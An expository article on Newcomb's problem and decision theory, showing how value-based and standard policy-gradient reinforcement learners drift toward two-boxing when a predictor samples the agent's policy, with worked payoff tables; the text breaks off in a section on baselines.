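# Policy gradients and evolutionary search when a predictor reads the policy

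## What happens when the environment can read an agent's policy?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the person and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and otherwise left the box empty. The person knows the rules, knows that the predictor is usually right, and cannot change what the boxes contain.

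The case for one-boxing is that it pays more on average. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that at R = 0.9 one-boxers get $900,000 on average and two-boxers $101,000. The same calculation favours one-boxing at any R above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. Two-boxers answer that the million is either in the opaque box already or it isn't, and that in both cases the second box adds $1,000. Philosophers call this a dominance argument, because two-boxing does better whatever the opaque box contains. Neal accepts it for any predictor that people could build with present methods, but makes an exception for one that simulates the person's thoughts in detail. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the person deliberating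 then cannot tell whether they are the simulation, whose choice determines what goes in the box.

The two camps are closer on what to do beforehand. Yudkowsky (2010) argues in *Timeless Decision Theory* that someone who could irrevocably resolve to one-box before the predictor's examination would cause the predictor to fill the box, so even a convinced two-boxer has reason to make the resolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a similar position, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are set. The million therefore depends on the disposition that the predictor examined, which is rather vague in a person but in a computer program that learns is a function that someone can write down, copy and run.

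### Newcomb's problem for a learning program

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards it receives. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the agent takes an action in some state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. Such an environment responds to the agent's actions without having access to π.

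*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a Newcomblike decision process (NDP). Like a Markov decision process (MDP), it has states, actions, a transition function, a bounded reward function and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight, but its transitions and rewards also depend on the agent's policy. The paper's motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose one car picks at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful days presumably earn more reward because fewer accidents outweigh longer trips. Now suppose many such cars are on the road and everyone has learned that they rarely take risks. Drivers cut in on them, which makes trips even longer and removes some of the safety gain. The reward for driving carefully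 today therefore depends on how the car drives in general. The model doesn't require the other drivers to be rational, unlike a game in economics, where the other players choose best responses.

Newcomb's problem is an NDP with a single state and two actions. Bell and colleagues scale the money down and make the prediction a separate random draw from the agent's own policy: an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.8 meets a full opaque box with probability 0.8, whichever action it then happens to take. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty. Two-boxing pays 15 or 5. These rewards form a payoff matrix M, whose entry M(a,b) is the reward for action a when the predictor expected action b:

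| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | 10 | 0 |
| **Takes both boxes** | 15 | 5 |

The small prize is now half the size of the large one, whereas in Nozick's version it was a thousandth. This makes the conflict easier to see in small numbers, but it also requires a more accurate predictor. One-boxers now do better on average only if the predictor's fixed accuracy R is above 75%.

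Two quantities follow from M. The action value q is the expected reward of one action while the policy, and so the prediction, stays fixed:

q_π(a) = Σ_b π(b) M(a,b)

The ex ante expected return J is the average reward of the policy as a whole, counting the environment's response to it:

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) q_π(a) = Σ_a Σ_b π(a) π(b) M(a,b)

For the agent that one-boxes with probability 0.8, one-boxing has the action value 0.8 × 10 = 8 and two-boxing has 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13. Its expected return is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 13 = 9. Two-boxing is worth exactly 5 more than one-boxing under this and every other policy. Yet Bell and colleagues point out that the expected return rises with the probability of one-boxing, so the best policy always one-boxes. Both facts follow from the formula for J, in which π appears twice, once for the action and once for the prediction, while q holds the second constant.

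An NDP also assigns a reward to actions that the policy never takes, so q is well defined even for an agent that always one-boxes. In problems with several steps, J becomes the expected sum of discounted rewards, and the best policy can depend on the agent's starting state, unlike in a Markov decision process.

### What the predictor sees

"The predictor knows the policy" can mean several things, and much depends on which one is meant. Throughout the table below, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.8 and the payoffs are the same, and only what the predictor sees and how it responds differ.

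| What the predictor sees | When it fills the opaque box | Average reward after one-boxing | Average reward after two-boxing | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action the agent will in fact take | If that action is one-boxing | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| The policy's probabilities | Only if one-boxing is certain | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| The policy's probabilities | If one-boxing is likelier than not | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| A sample from the policy | If the sample is one-boxing | 8 | 13 | 9 |

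A predictor can see the coming action even when the agent randomizes. Computers normally produce random numbers from a seed, a starting number that fixes the whole sequence, so anyone who has both the program and the seed can work out what the program will do. Neal gives a human example, in which a person decides "at random" by checking whether the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. A sufficiently detailed simulation of that person's thoughts would include the result. Bell and colleagues observe that Newcomb's problem with such a predictor is an ordinary Markov decision process. The reward depends only on the action, 10 for one box and 5 for two, so a standard learner will learn to take one box.

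A predictor that sees an agent's probabilities can respond to them in any way. Nozick stipulated, in an endnote that Neal discusses and finds arbitrary, that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomizes. In the scaled-down problem, this rule gives 10 to an agent that is certain to one-box, but only 5(1 − p) to an agent that one-boxes with any lower probability p. Among policies that randomize, less one-boxing is therefore always better, so a method that improves a randomizing policy by small steps would move away from the best policy. If the predictor instead fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than not, the agent does best to one-box just over half the time, earning 12.45 at p = 0.51. No policy is optimal under this rule, because the agent can always earn slightly more by moving p closer to one half. Both rules make the reward jump at an exact probability.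 By contrast, Bell and colleagues work mainly with continuous NDPs, in which a small change of policy makes only a small change to rewards and transitions, and an optimal policy always exists.

They also have a practical reason to expect continuity. Reading exact action probabilities out of a program's source code may not be feasible, but a predictor can always run the program several times and count how often it takes each action. In the simplest case, it runs the policy once with a fresh seed and acts on the result. This is the separate draw in their version of Newcomb's problem. It has the same effect as a rule Neal credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, under which a predictor who expects the agent to one-box with probability p fills the box with probability p. Such a predictor's accuracy depends on the policy. Its draw matches the agent's action every time if the agent is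 deterministic, 68% of the time if the agent one-boxes with probability 0.8, and half the time if the agent tosses a fair coin.

In Newcomb's problem, J is the same whether the predictor sees the agent's action or a separate sample from its policy, because the two prizes add. The agent in the table averages 9 either way. But to a learner that compares the rewards following each action, one-boxing looks better by 5 when the predictor has the seed and so sees the action, and two-boxing looks better by 5 when the predictor draws a separate sample. In other problems, J changes too. If the agent does well only when the predictor guesses wrong, randomizing helps against a predictor that samples but not against one that has the seed.

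### Judging an act and judging a policy

Decision theorists have several standards for what the agent ought to do, which differ in what they hold fixed when comparing the options. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks each act by how good an outcome the agent should expect on learning that it had performed that act. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the rule as choosing the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), where U is utility, A is the act, and the expectation is taken under the agent's own beliefs. In Nozick's problem, one-boxing is evidence that the box is full, so an EDT agent one-boxes whenever R exceeds 0.5005.

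Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. In Sjölander's notation, the agent maximizes E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a and changed only what is causally downstream of it. The prediction is not downstream, so the intervention doesn't change it, and a CDT agent two-boxes at every level of predictor accuracy. When a predictor samples the policy, a CDT agent compares the two acts by their action values, which are 8 and 13 in the example above.

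An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best before any observation and then follows it whatever it observes. The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), though that version chose an output for the particular input received. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives the later rule, in which the agent chooses, from all possible mappings from inputs to outputs, the mapping f with the highest expected utility EU(f), and returns f(X) when it receives an input X. In the scaled-down Newcomb's problem, this means maximizing J, which leads to one-boxing.

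The words "before any observation" make no difference in Newcomb's problem, where the agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses, but they matter in Dai's example of counterfactual mugging. A being tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that starts with $100 ends up with $5,050 on average if its policy is to pay, and with $100 if its policy is to refuse. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents refuse at that point, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

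The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability, a test of whether a choice is still best once it has been made. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990) defines an act as ratifiable if no other act has a higher expected utility when the states of the world are weighted by their probabilities given that one will perform the chosen act. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest action value under that same policy. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing fails because, under that policy, one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 15. Always two-boxing is the only policy that passes, since under it two-boxing is worth 5 and one-boxing is worth 0. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable.

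### Learning action values and searching over policies

Many learning methods are value-based, and ratifiability describes where their learning can end. A value-based learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action earns, moves the estimate toward the rewards it receives, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate, apart from some exploration. If it one-boxes with probability 0.8, it will find that one-boxing earns about 8 and two-boxing about 13, so it two-boxes more. The predictor then predicts one-boxing less often and both averages fall, but two-boxing stays 5 ahead until the agent always two-boxes and earns 5. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent's choices become greedy in the limit and its estimates become accurate for whatever policy it settles on, any policy it converges to must be ratifiable. They show that standard methods such as Q-learning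 meet the accuracy condition in continuous NDPs, provided that the agent tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent converges, and in some NDPs it cannot. The theorem also does not fully cover an agent that stops exploring, which might one-box forever without finding out what two-boxing earns. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, take the result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, for further work.

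Methods of that sort need no estimate of what each action is worth. They give the policy adjustable parameters, written θ, and change the parameters so that the policy as a whole earns more. A common choice is the softmax policy, which has one parameter per action and turns them into probabilities:

π_θ(a) = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

With two actions, only the difference between their parameters matters. A difference of 0 gives each action a probability of 0.5, while a difference in favour of one-boxing of 1.39 gives it a probability of 0.8, and 4.6 gives it 0.99. No finite difference gives exactly 0 or 1, so the agent can approach a deterministic policy but never reach it. Value-based agents often use the same formula, but they replace θ_a with Q(a), their estimate of what action a earns, divided by a temperature that sets how random the choice is. Their probabilities depend on those estimates,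 whereas θ can take any value that raises the return.

Gradient ascent is the simplest way to search. The gradient ∇J(θ) is the list of slopes of J with respect to each parameter, and the method repeatedly takes a small step uphill:

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

where α is the step size. What the slope measures is easiest to see from two neighbouring policies. Raising the probability of one-boxing from 0.80 to 0.81 raises the expected return from 9 to 9.05, although one-boxing is worth 5 less than two-boxing under both policies. The agent gives up 0.05 by taking the second box a little less often and gains 0.10 because the predictor fills the opaque box a little more often. A learner usually has no formula for J, however, and must estimate the slope from the rewards it happens to receive. The standard estimate picks up the loss of 0.05 and leaves out the gain of 0.10.

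## Why does maximizing expected return favour one-boxing?

Raising the probability of one-boxing by one percentage point adds 0.05 to the expected return from any starting point, not only from 0.80. To see why, let p be the probability of one-boxing and write the policy as a column of two numbers, π = (p, 1 − p). A predictor that samples from the policy expects one-boxing with probability p and two-boxing with probability 1 − p. Each row of the payoff matrix M holds what one action pays under the two predictions, so multiplying M by π gives the two action values:

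Mπ = (10p, 15p + 5(1 − p)) = (10p, 5 + 10p)

The agent draws its own action with the same probabilities. Its expected return is therefore the action values weighted by π a second time, where πᵀ is the column π laid out as a row:

J(π) = πᵀMπ = p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing, p | q of one-boxing | q of two-boxing | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
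| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing stays 5 ahead throughout, yet J rises by 5 from the top row to the bottom.

The reward of 15, which makes two-boxing attractive, comes only when the agent takes both boxes after the predictor's sample was one-boxing. The agent is equally likely to take one box and find it empty, for a reward of 0. Each mismatch has probability p(1 − p), or 16% at p = 0.8, so under any policy a mismatch is worth 7.5 on average. If M gave 7.5 for both mismatches, every policy's expected return would be unchanged, but one-boxing would give 2.5 more than two-boxing under either prediction. The dominance argument for two-boxing changes the agent's action while holding the prediction fixed, and a change of policy can't do that, because p sets the probabilities of both.

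The expected return J is linear in the probability of one-boxing here because taking both boxes pays the sum of the two prizes. With other payoffs, the squared terms don't cancel, and J can be highest at a policy that randomizes.

### A predictor that makes mistakes

Aryal and colleagues study a version with an imperfect predictor and a smaller temptation. The transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing, so one-boxing pays 10 or 0 and two-boxing pays 11 or 1. The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, and it predicts one-boxing with probability

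(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)

This is what happens if the predictor samples from the policy with probability 2α − 1 and otherwise tosses a fair coin. At α = 1 it always samples, and at α = 0.5 it always tosses the coin. For an agent that always acts the same way, α is the chance that the prediction is right.

The agent gets 10 whenever the predictor expects one-boxing and 1 whenever it takes the second box, so

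J = 10[(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + [10(2α − 1) − 1]p

The slope of expected return in p is 10(2α − 1) − 1. Switching from always two-boxing to always one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 2α − 1, which adds 10(2α − 1) to the expected return, but gives up the 1 in the transparent box. The slope is zero at α = 0.55 and positive above it.

| Accuracy α | J if always one-boxing | J if always two-boxing | Slope of J |
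|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The best achievable return is lowest when the predictor's accuracy is at the threshold, where every policy earns 5.5. A predictor only slightly better than chance slightly lowers the return from two-boxing, but it doesn't raise the return from one-boxing enough to make one-boxing better. By the same calculation, for a large prize L and a small prize s, one-boxing is the best policy when the accuracy α exceeds ½(1 + s/L). This formula gives a threshold of 75% for prizes of 10 and 5, and 50.05% for Nozick's prizes.

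Sjölander derives the same condition by imagining a policy-maker, such as a legislator, who can get a whole population to follow one decision theory and wants the highest average utility. Suppose that agents' beliefs are correct and that the predictor is good enough for evidential agents to one-box. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor predicts two-boxing when everyone follows causal decision theory than when everyone follows evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory then does better when Δ < s/L, and evidential decision theory does better when Δ > s/L. For the predictor above, Δ = α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, so the two thresholds are the same.

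Sjölander's analysis also shows that the case for one-boxing assumes the prediction would change if the policy did. A predictor might use age, sex and education, which adopting a new decision theory doesn't change, or eye movements, body language and neural activity, which it might. A predictor that uses only age could be right 90% of the time in a population where the old mostly one-box and the young mostly two-box. Switching from two-boxing to one-boxing doesn't change a person's age, so for that person Δ is zero and switching only loses them the small prize. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't make one-boxing the best policy. The assumption holds automatically when the predictor runs the agent's own program.

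### An agent that compares whole policies

Aryal and colleagues used the 10/0/11/1 game to test an agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents that may have no correct model of their environment. Such an agent can consider several descriptions of the world without assigning them probabilities. It rates each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of those descriptions, then picks the highest-rated policy.

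In the Newcomb experiment, the agent already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn. It keeps a grid of candidate policies with different probabilities of one-boxing. In each round it calculates what each candidate would earn, given how the predictor would respond to it, and selects the best one. It then draws an action from that policy and passes both the policy and the action to the environment. The results were averaged over 1,000 episodes and compared with the calculated optimum across the range of accuracies. The agent consistently chose the best policy, two-boxing when the predictor's accuracy was below 0.55 and one-boxing when it was above, and earned the corresponding reward.

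This experiment checks that the program works, but it is weak evidence for anything distinctive about infra-Bayesianism. With only one description of the world, the worst case is the only case, so the agent calculates J for each policy and picks the policy with the largest value. Any program that did the same arithmetic would pass. The experiment also doesn't show that an agent could find the best policy from rewards alone, without being told the payoffs and the accuracy.

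The paper compares its agent with causal and evidential decision theory by argument, since the plotted results show only the agent and the optimum. It argues that a causal agent would two-box and miss the large prize, and that an evidential agent would one-box for the wrong reason, because such an agent misrepresents the causal structure of the problem and could go wrong in similar cases. The experiment can't test that last claim, because the evidential agent and the paper's agent would both one-box in this game.

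### Choosing a policy as a first move

Bell and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophical literature on ratifiability, between a decision and the act it selects. In their setting, the policy is the decision and the action sampled from it is the act. J ranks decisions, and q ranks acts given a decision.

Suppose the predictor samples from a policy μ and the agent acts on a separate policy π. The expected reward is then πᵀMμ. For every fixed μ, the best π is to two-box. If μ always one-boxes and π always two-boxes, the agent gets 15 in the 10/0/15/5 game. J is the same expression with π and μ required to be equal, and under that constraint no policy can average 15.

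Game theory has a close parallel in the player who moves first and whose move the other player can see. Game theorists call this player a Stackelberg leader. A leader can gain by committing to a strategy that it would like to abandon once the other side has responded. A firm might announce a large output to keep a rival's output down, for example, and then wish that it could produce less. In Newcomb's problem the agent adopts a policy, the predictor responds, and the agent carries out the policy. Causal decision theory applied at the first of these steps also recommends one-boxing, for the reason that Yudkowsky gave about resolving in advance. (Once the agent observes something before it acts, the comparison between choosing in advance and choosing on the spot becomes more complicated.)

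The parallel is imperfect, since the predictor follows a fixed rule and may have no goal of its own. But in both cases the commitment has to hold. If a leader could secretly change its mind after the other side responded, it would, and the other side, if it knew this, would ignore the announcement. A program that the predictor has copied and run is committed in this sense as long as nobody changes its parameters between the prediction and the action.

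### Does the higher return make one-boxing rational?

One-boxers often argue from averages like these, asking why two-boxers end up poorer if two-boxing is the rational choice. The philosopher David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, gives the causal theorist's answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* He says that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the million wasn't there when they chose. He quotes a moral that Gibbard and Harper (1978) drew from the problem in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, that if a good predictor pays people well for being predictably irrational, then irrational people will do well. Lewis suggests calling irrationality "pre-rewarded", so that nobody thinks the irrational act caused the money.

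On this reply, the numbers in the first table are right but don't show which act is rational. An agent that always one-boxes earns 10 because its box is always full, and it leaves 5 behind each time. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, makes the argument from the agent's point of view. Someone who knows they have the character of a one-boxer can work out that the predictor has almost certainly filled the box. They then have an obvious reason to take both boxes, even while expecting not to. Pruss compares this to weakness of will, where people foresee that they won't do what is rational. This reason to take both boxes is also why always one-boxing fails the test of ratifiability.

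But Lewis did not think this reply should persuade a one-boxer. Two-boxers want everyone to accept that a predictor could reward irrationality under any account of what rationality is. To test this, Lewis supposed that evidential decision theory defines rationality correctly, and imagined a predictor that leaves a million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by that definition. The participants know the predictor's rule and trust its predictions.

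- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, then the million goes to one-boxers. Taking one box is now excellent evidence of a million, which makes it the rational choice.
- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, then the million goes to two-boxers, and two-boxing becomes rational in the same way.
- If the choices are exactly tied, neither is irrational and nobody gets a million. But then two-boxing is better by a thousand, so they aren't tied.

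All of these contradict themselves, so no such predictor is possible. By the evidential standard, an irrational choice can't be richly rewarded in advance unless the reward comes as a surprise. Lewis concludes that the argument ends in a standoff where each side can consistently hold its position. *Richness and rationality* (2018) likewise argues that comparing wealth doesn't settle the debate about causal decision theory.

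If an environment penalized the policy with the highest expected return, J, enough to make it do worse than another policy, that other policy would have the highest J, because J already includes the environment's response. A policy that maximizes J can therefore never be expected to earn less than another policy in the same environment. A one-boxer can take this as a sign that J is a good standard. To a causal theorist, it shows only that J measures how much return a disposition earns, which nobody disputed.

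Several philosophers have tried to show that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that express it. David Gauthier defended this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that a person does best to be disposed to cooperate with others who are similarly disposed, because people can often tell who has this disposition and will exclude those who don't. Applied to Newcomb's problem, his view makes one-boxing rational even after the contents of the boxes are fixed.

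A common objection is that some useful dispositions produce acts that hardly anyone would call rational. Pruss (2010) describes a person who will be killed if thought to be a rational witness to a crime. That person would benefit from being irrational, but it doesn't follow that the irrational things they then do are rational. He adds that the best disposition depends on which situations a person will meet. A disposition to one-box is better if the only situations are Newcomb problems with a good predictor. A disposition to two-box would be better under a dictator who killed everyone without it, or where people wrongly believe that the predictor is accurate.

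An agent playing the 10/0/11/1 game might be unable to tell whether it faces a perfect predictor or one that tosses a coin. The slope of J is 9 against the perfect predictor and −1 against the coin. If a fraction w of the agent's games are against the perfect predictor, the overall slope is 9w − (1 − w) = 10w − 1, so one-boxing is the better policy when w is more than a tenth. The policy that maximizes J therefore depends on the mix of environments, whereas the dominance argument recommends two-boxing for any mix.

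Other writers deny that an act can be assessed apart from the policy that produced it. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for assessing the two separately and quotes Yudkowsky as an opponent. Yudkowsky holds that a rational agent never ends up envying someone else's mere choices. By this standard, a two-boxer who envies the one-boxer's choice and nothing else has chosen badly. A commenter on the post argues that to two-box, an agent would have to execute some instruction in its source code, and the predictor would have read that instruction and left the box empty.

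*notes on can you control the past* describes a similar idea in terms of the decision procedure. The person in front of the boxes doesn't control the past, but their procedure may also have run inside the predictor, and it controls what follows from each run. This closely fits the sampling predictor, which calls the same function π that the agent later calls. J adds up the effects of both calls, while q adds up only those of the second.

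Causal theorists don't accept that this settles what to do at the second call. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* argues that an agent controls only its current choice, so it should ignore better outcomes that would have required other choices, or other people's choices. Much also depends on whether the agent can still change its mind. Neal insists that participants in Newcomb's problem have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes and are free to reach a new conclusion. He rejects the view, which he attributes to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, that deliberation merely reveals a decision that already existed. His position is reasonable for people, because a predictor with present-day methods can study them only from the outside. It is harder to apply to a program with fixed parameters, because any reconsidering the program does is part of the computation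 that the predictor ran.

Some of the remaining disagreement concerns the word "if". Gibbard and Harper judge an act by what would have happened if the agent had done otherwise, with the past held fixed. In ordinary speech people sometimes let the past vary too, as when someone who needs eight hours of sleep says that if they had got up at six, they would have gone to bed at ten. *Two-boxing is irrational* uses this example but doesn't argue about English usage, and lets Gibbard and Harper stipulate their reading. The remaining question is whether a rational agent should use their reading when choosing, and calculating J doesn't answer it.

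## Why can standard policy gradients still learn to two-box?

Policy-gradient methods are meant to increase expected return, whether or not a high expected return makes one-boxing rational. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) contrasts them with value-based methods, which pursue that objective only indirectly. A policy-gradient learner would one-box if it followed the true gradient of J, but in practice it relies on an estimate that is guaranteed to be correct only if the environment doesn't respond to the policy.

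### Where the estimate comes from

Take a problem with one state, where the reward r(a) depends only on the action. The expected return is J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) r(a). Changing θ changes the probabilities in this sum and nothing else, so

∇J(θ) = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a) r(a)

A learner can't calculate this directly, because it gets a reward only for the action it takes. But the derivative of log π is ∇π/π, so ∇π can be rewritten as π ∇log π:

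∇J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) ∇log π_θ(a) r(a)

The right-hand side is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so the learner can estimate it by drawing an action and multiplying the reward by ∇log π_θ(a), the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. This product is called the score-function estimator because statisticians call ∇log π the score. Averaged over many draws, it equals ∇J. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, multiplies the product by the step size and adds the result to θ after each episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

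In problems with several steps, the policy also influences which states the agent reaches, and it isn't obvious how to count that influence. The policy-gradient theorem does so. Let V(s) be the expected sum of discounted rewards from state s onwards, and let q(s,a) be the same sum if the agent first takes action a. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives a proof that runs as follows:

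1. The value of a state is the average of its action values, V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) q(s,a).
2. The product rule splits the gradient in two: ∇V(s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) q(s,a) + Σ_a π(a|s) ∇q(s,a).
3. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′.
4. Neither r nor P depends on θ, so ∇q(s,a) = γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) ∇V(s′).
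5. Putting this into step 2 expresses the gradient at one state through the gradient at the next. Repeating the substitution leaves a sum over all the states that the agent visits.

The result is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) q(s_t,a_t) ]

which again needs nothing except the agent's own actions and the rewards that follow them.

Step 4 assumes that rewards and transitions for a given action don't depend on the policy, which fails when a predictor reads the policy. Lehmann's longer proof makes the same assumption. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, drops the environment's terms because the policy's parameters don't enter the transition model. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the step as a simplification in which only the policy depends on θ, even though the policy also influences which states the agent visits. The theorem is exact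 in a Markov decision process, not an approximation as this description suggests, because the policy influences later states only through its actions, and step 5 accounts for all of that influence.

In a Newcomblike decision process, r and P take the policy as an input, so step 4 needs two more terms:

∇q(s,a) = ∇_θ r(s,a,π_θ) + γ Σ_s′ ∇_θ P(s′|s,a,π_θ) V(s′) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a,π_θ) ∇V(s′)

When the policy changes, the reward for a fixed action can change, and so can where that action leads. The score-function estimator has no term for either change.

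Researchers have long known about terms like these. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) adds a gradient of the reward to its estimator when the reward depends directly on θ. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies environments that shift in response to a policy, and isolates an error term that disappears when transitions don't depend on the policy.

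### A cost of 5 and a gain of 10

The 10/0/15/5 version of Newcomb's problem has no next state, so only the reward term is missing. Because J(π) = πᵀMπ contains the policy twice, the product rule gives two sums:

∇J(θ) = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a) (Mπ)(a) + Σ_b ∇π_θ(b) (Mᵀπ)(b)

Here Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The first sum is the score part, which the standard estimator measures, since the entries of Mπ are the action values. The second is the predictor part. The entry (Mᵀπ)(b) is the average reward the agent gets when the predictor expects action b, averaging over what the agent then does. For an agent that one-boxes with probability p = 0.9, the numbers are:

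| | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mπ: average reward when the agent takes this action | 9 | 14 | −5 |
| Mᵀπ: average reward when the predictor expects this action | 10.5 | 0.5 | +10 |
| Sum | 19.5 | 14.5 | +5 |

The entries change with p, but the differences don't. The −5 is the small prize that a one-boxer gives up, and the +10 is the large prize that the predictor puts in the box. They add up to the slope of +5 found earlier. A learner that follows only the score part moves toward two-boxing at every p, which lowers its expected return.

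The standard estimator can still point the right way when a predictor samples the policy. If M is symmetric (M = Mᵀ), the two parts are equal and the estimator gives exactly half of the true gradient, so the learner climbs J at half speed. Newcomb's problem becomes symmetric if both mismatches between action and prediction pay 7.5. This leaves J unchanged at every policy, but the score part becomes +2.5 and the learner one-boxes instead of two-boxing. The outcome changes because the learner's updates depend on how the rewards are divided between the actions, while J does not.

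In the 10/0/11/1 game that Aryal and colleagues used, the size of the standard estimator's error depends on the predictor's accuracy α. The slope is 10(2α − 1) − 1, where −1 is the score part and 10(2α − 1) is the predictor part. The standard estimator includes only the score part, so it is exactly right when the predictor guesses at random (α = 0.5) and has the wrong sign when α exceeds 0.55.

### Following the updates from p = 0.9

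Let θ now stand for the difference between the softmax parameters of one-boxing and two-boxing. The probability of one-boxing is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and its slope in θ is p(1 − p). The score is 1 − p after one-boxing and −p after two-boxing. At p = 0.9, where θ = 2.20, an episode can go four ways:

| Agent takes | Predictor expected | Probability | Reward | Score × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 0.81 | 10 | +1.0 |
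| One box | Both boxes | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes | One box | 0.09 | 15 | −13.5 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 0.01 | 5 | −4.5 |

In 81% of episodes, the update makes one-boxing more likely. These updates are small because the agent already one-boxes nearly all the time, while the occasional two-boxing episode produces a large update toward two-boxing. The average update is 0.81 − 1.215 − 0.045 = −0.45, whereas the true slope of J in θ is +0.45.

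The next table applies the average update repeatedly with a step size of 1, and compares it with what happens if the learner uses the full gradient. (A real learner would need a smaller step size, since a single update of −13.5 would all but eliminate one-boxing.)

| Updates | p, standard estimator | J | p, full gradient | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.50 | 0.90 | 9.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 9.26 | 0.93 | 9.67 |
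| 2 | 0.75 | 8.77 | 0.95 | 9.75 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 7.73 | 0.96 | 9.80 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 6.29 | 0.97 | 9.84 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 5.59 | 0.97 | 9.86 |

A learner can't easily detect a problem from one episode to the next. As with a value-based learner, two-boxing keeps getting 5 more reward than one-boxing while the average reward falls. A plot of J against time would show the fall, but the update rule doesn't use that information.

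### Baselines, critics and surrogate objectives

Practical policy-gradient algorithms add to REINFORCE, mostly to reduce noise or keep the policy from changing too quickly. None of the standard additions supplies the part of the gradient that comes from the policy's effect on the predictor.

A baseline is a number subtracted from the reward before multiplying by the score. It doesn't change the average update, because the score averages zero. At p = 0.9, the score is 0.1 in 90% of episodes and −0.9 in the other 10%. With the average reward of 9.5 as the baseline, the four updates in the table above become +0.05, −0.95, −4.95 and +4.05. Their average is still −0.45, but their standard deviation drops from about 4.1 to 1.5, so the learner finds the wrong direction more reliably.

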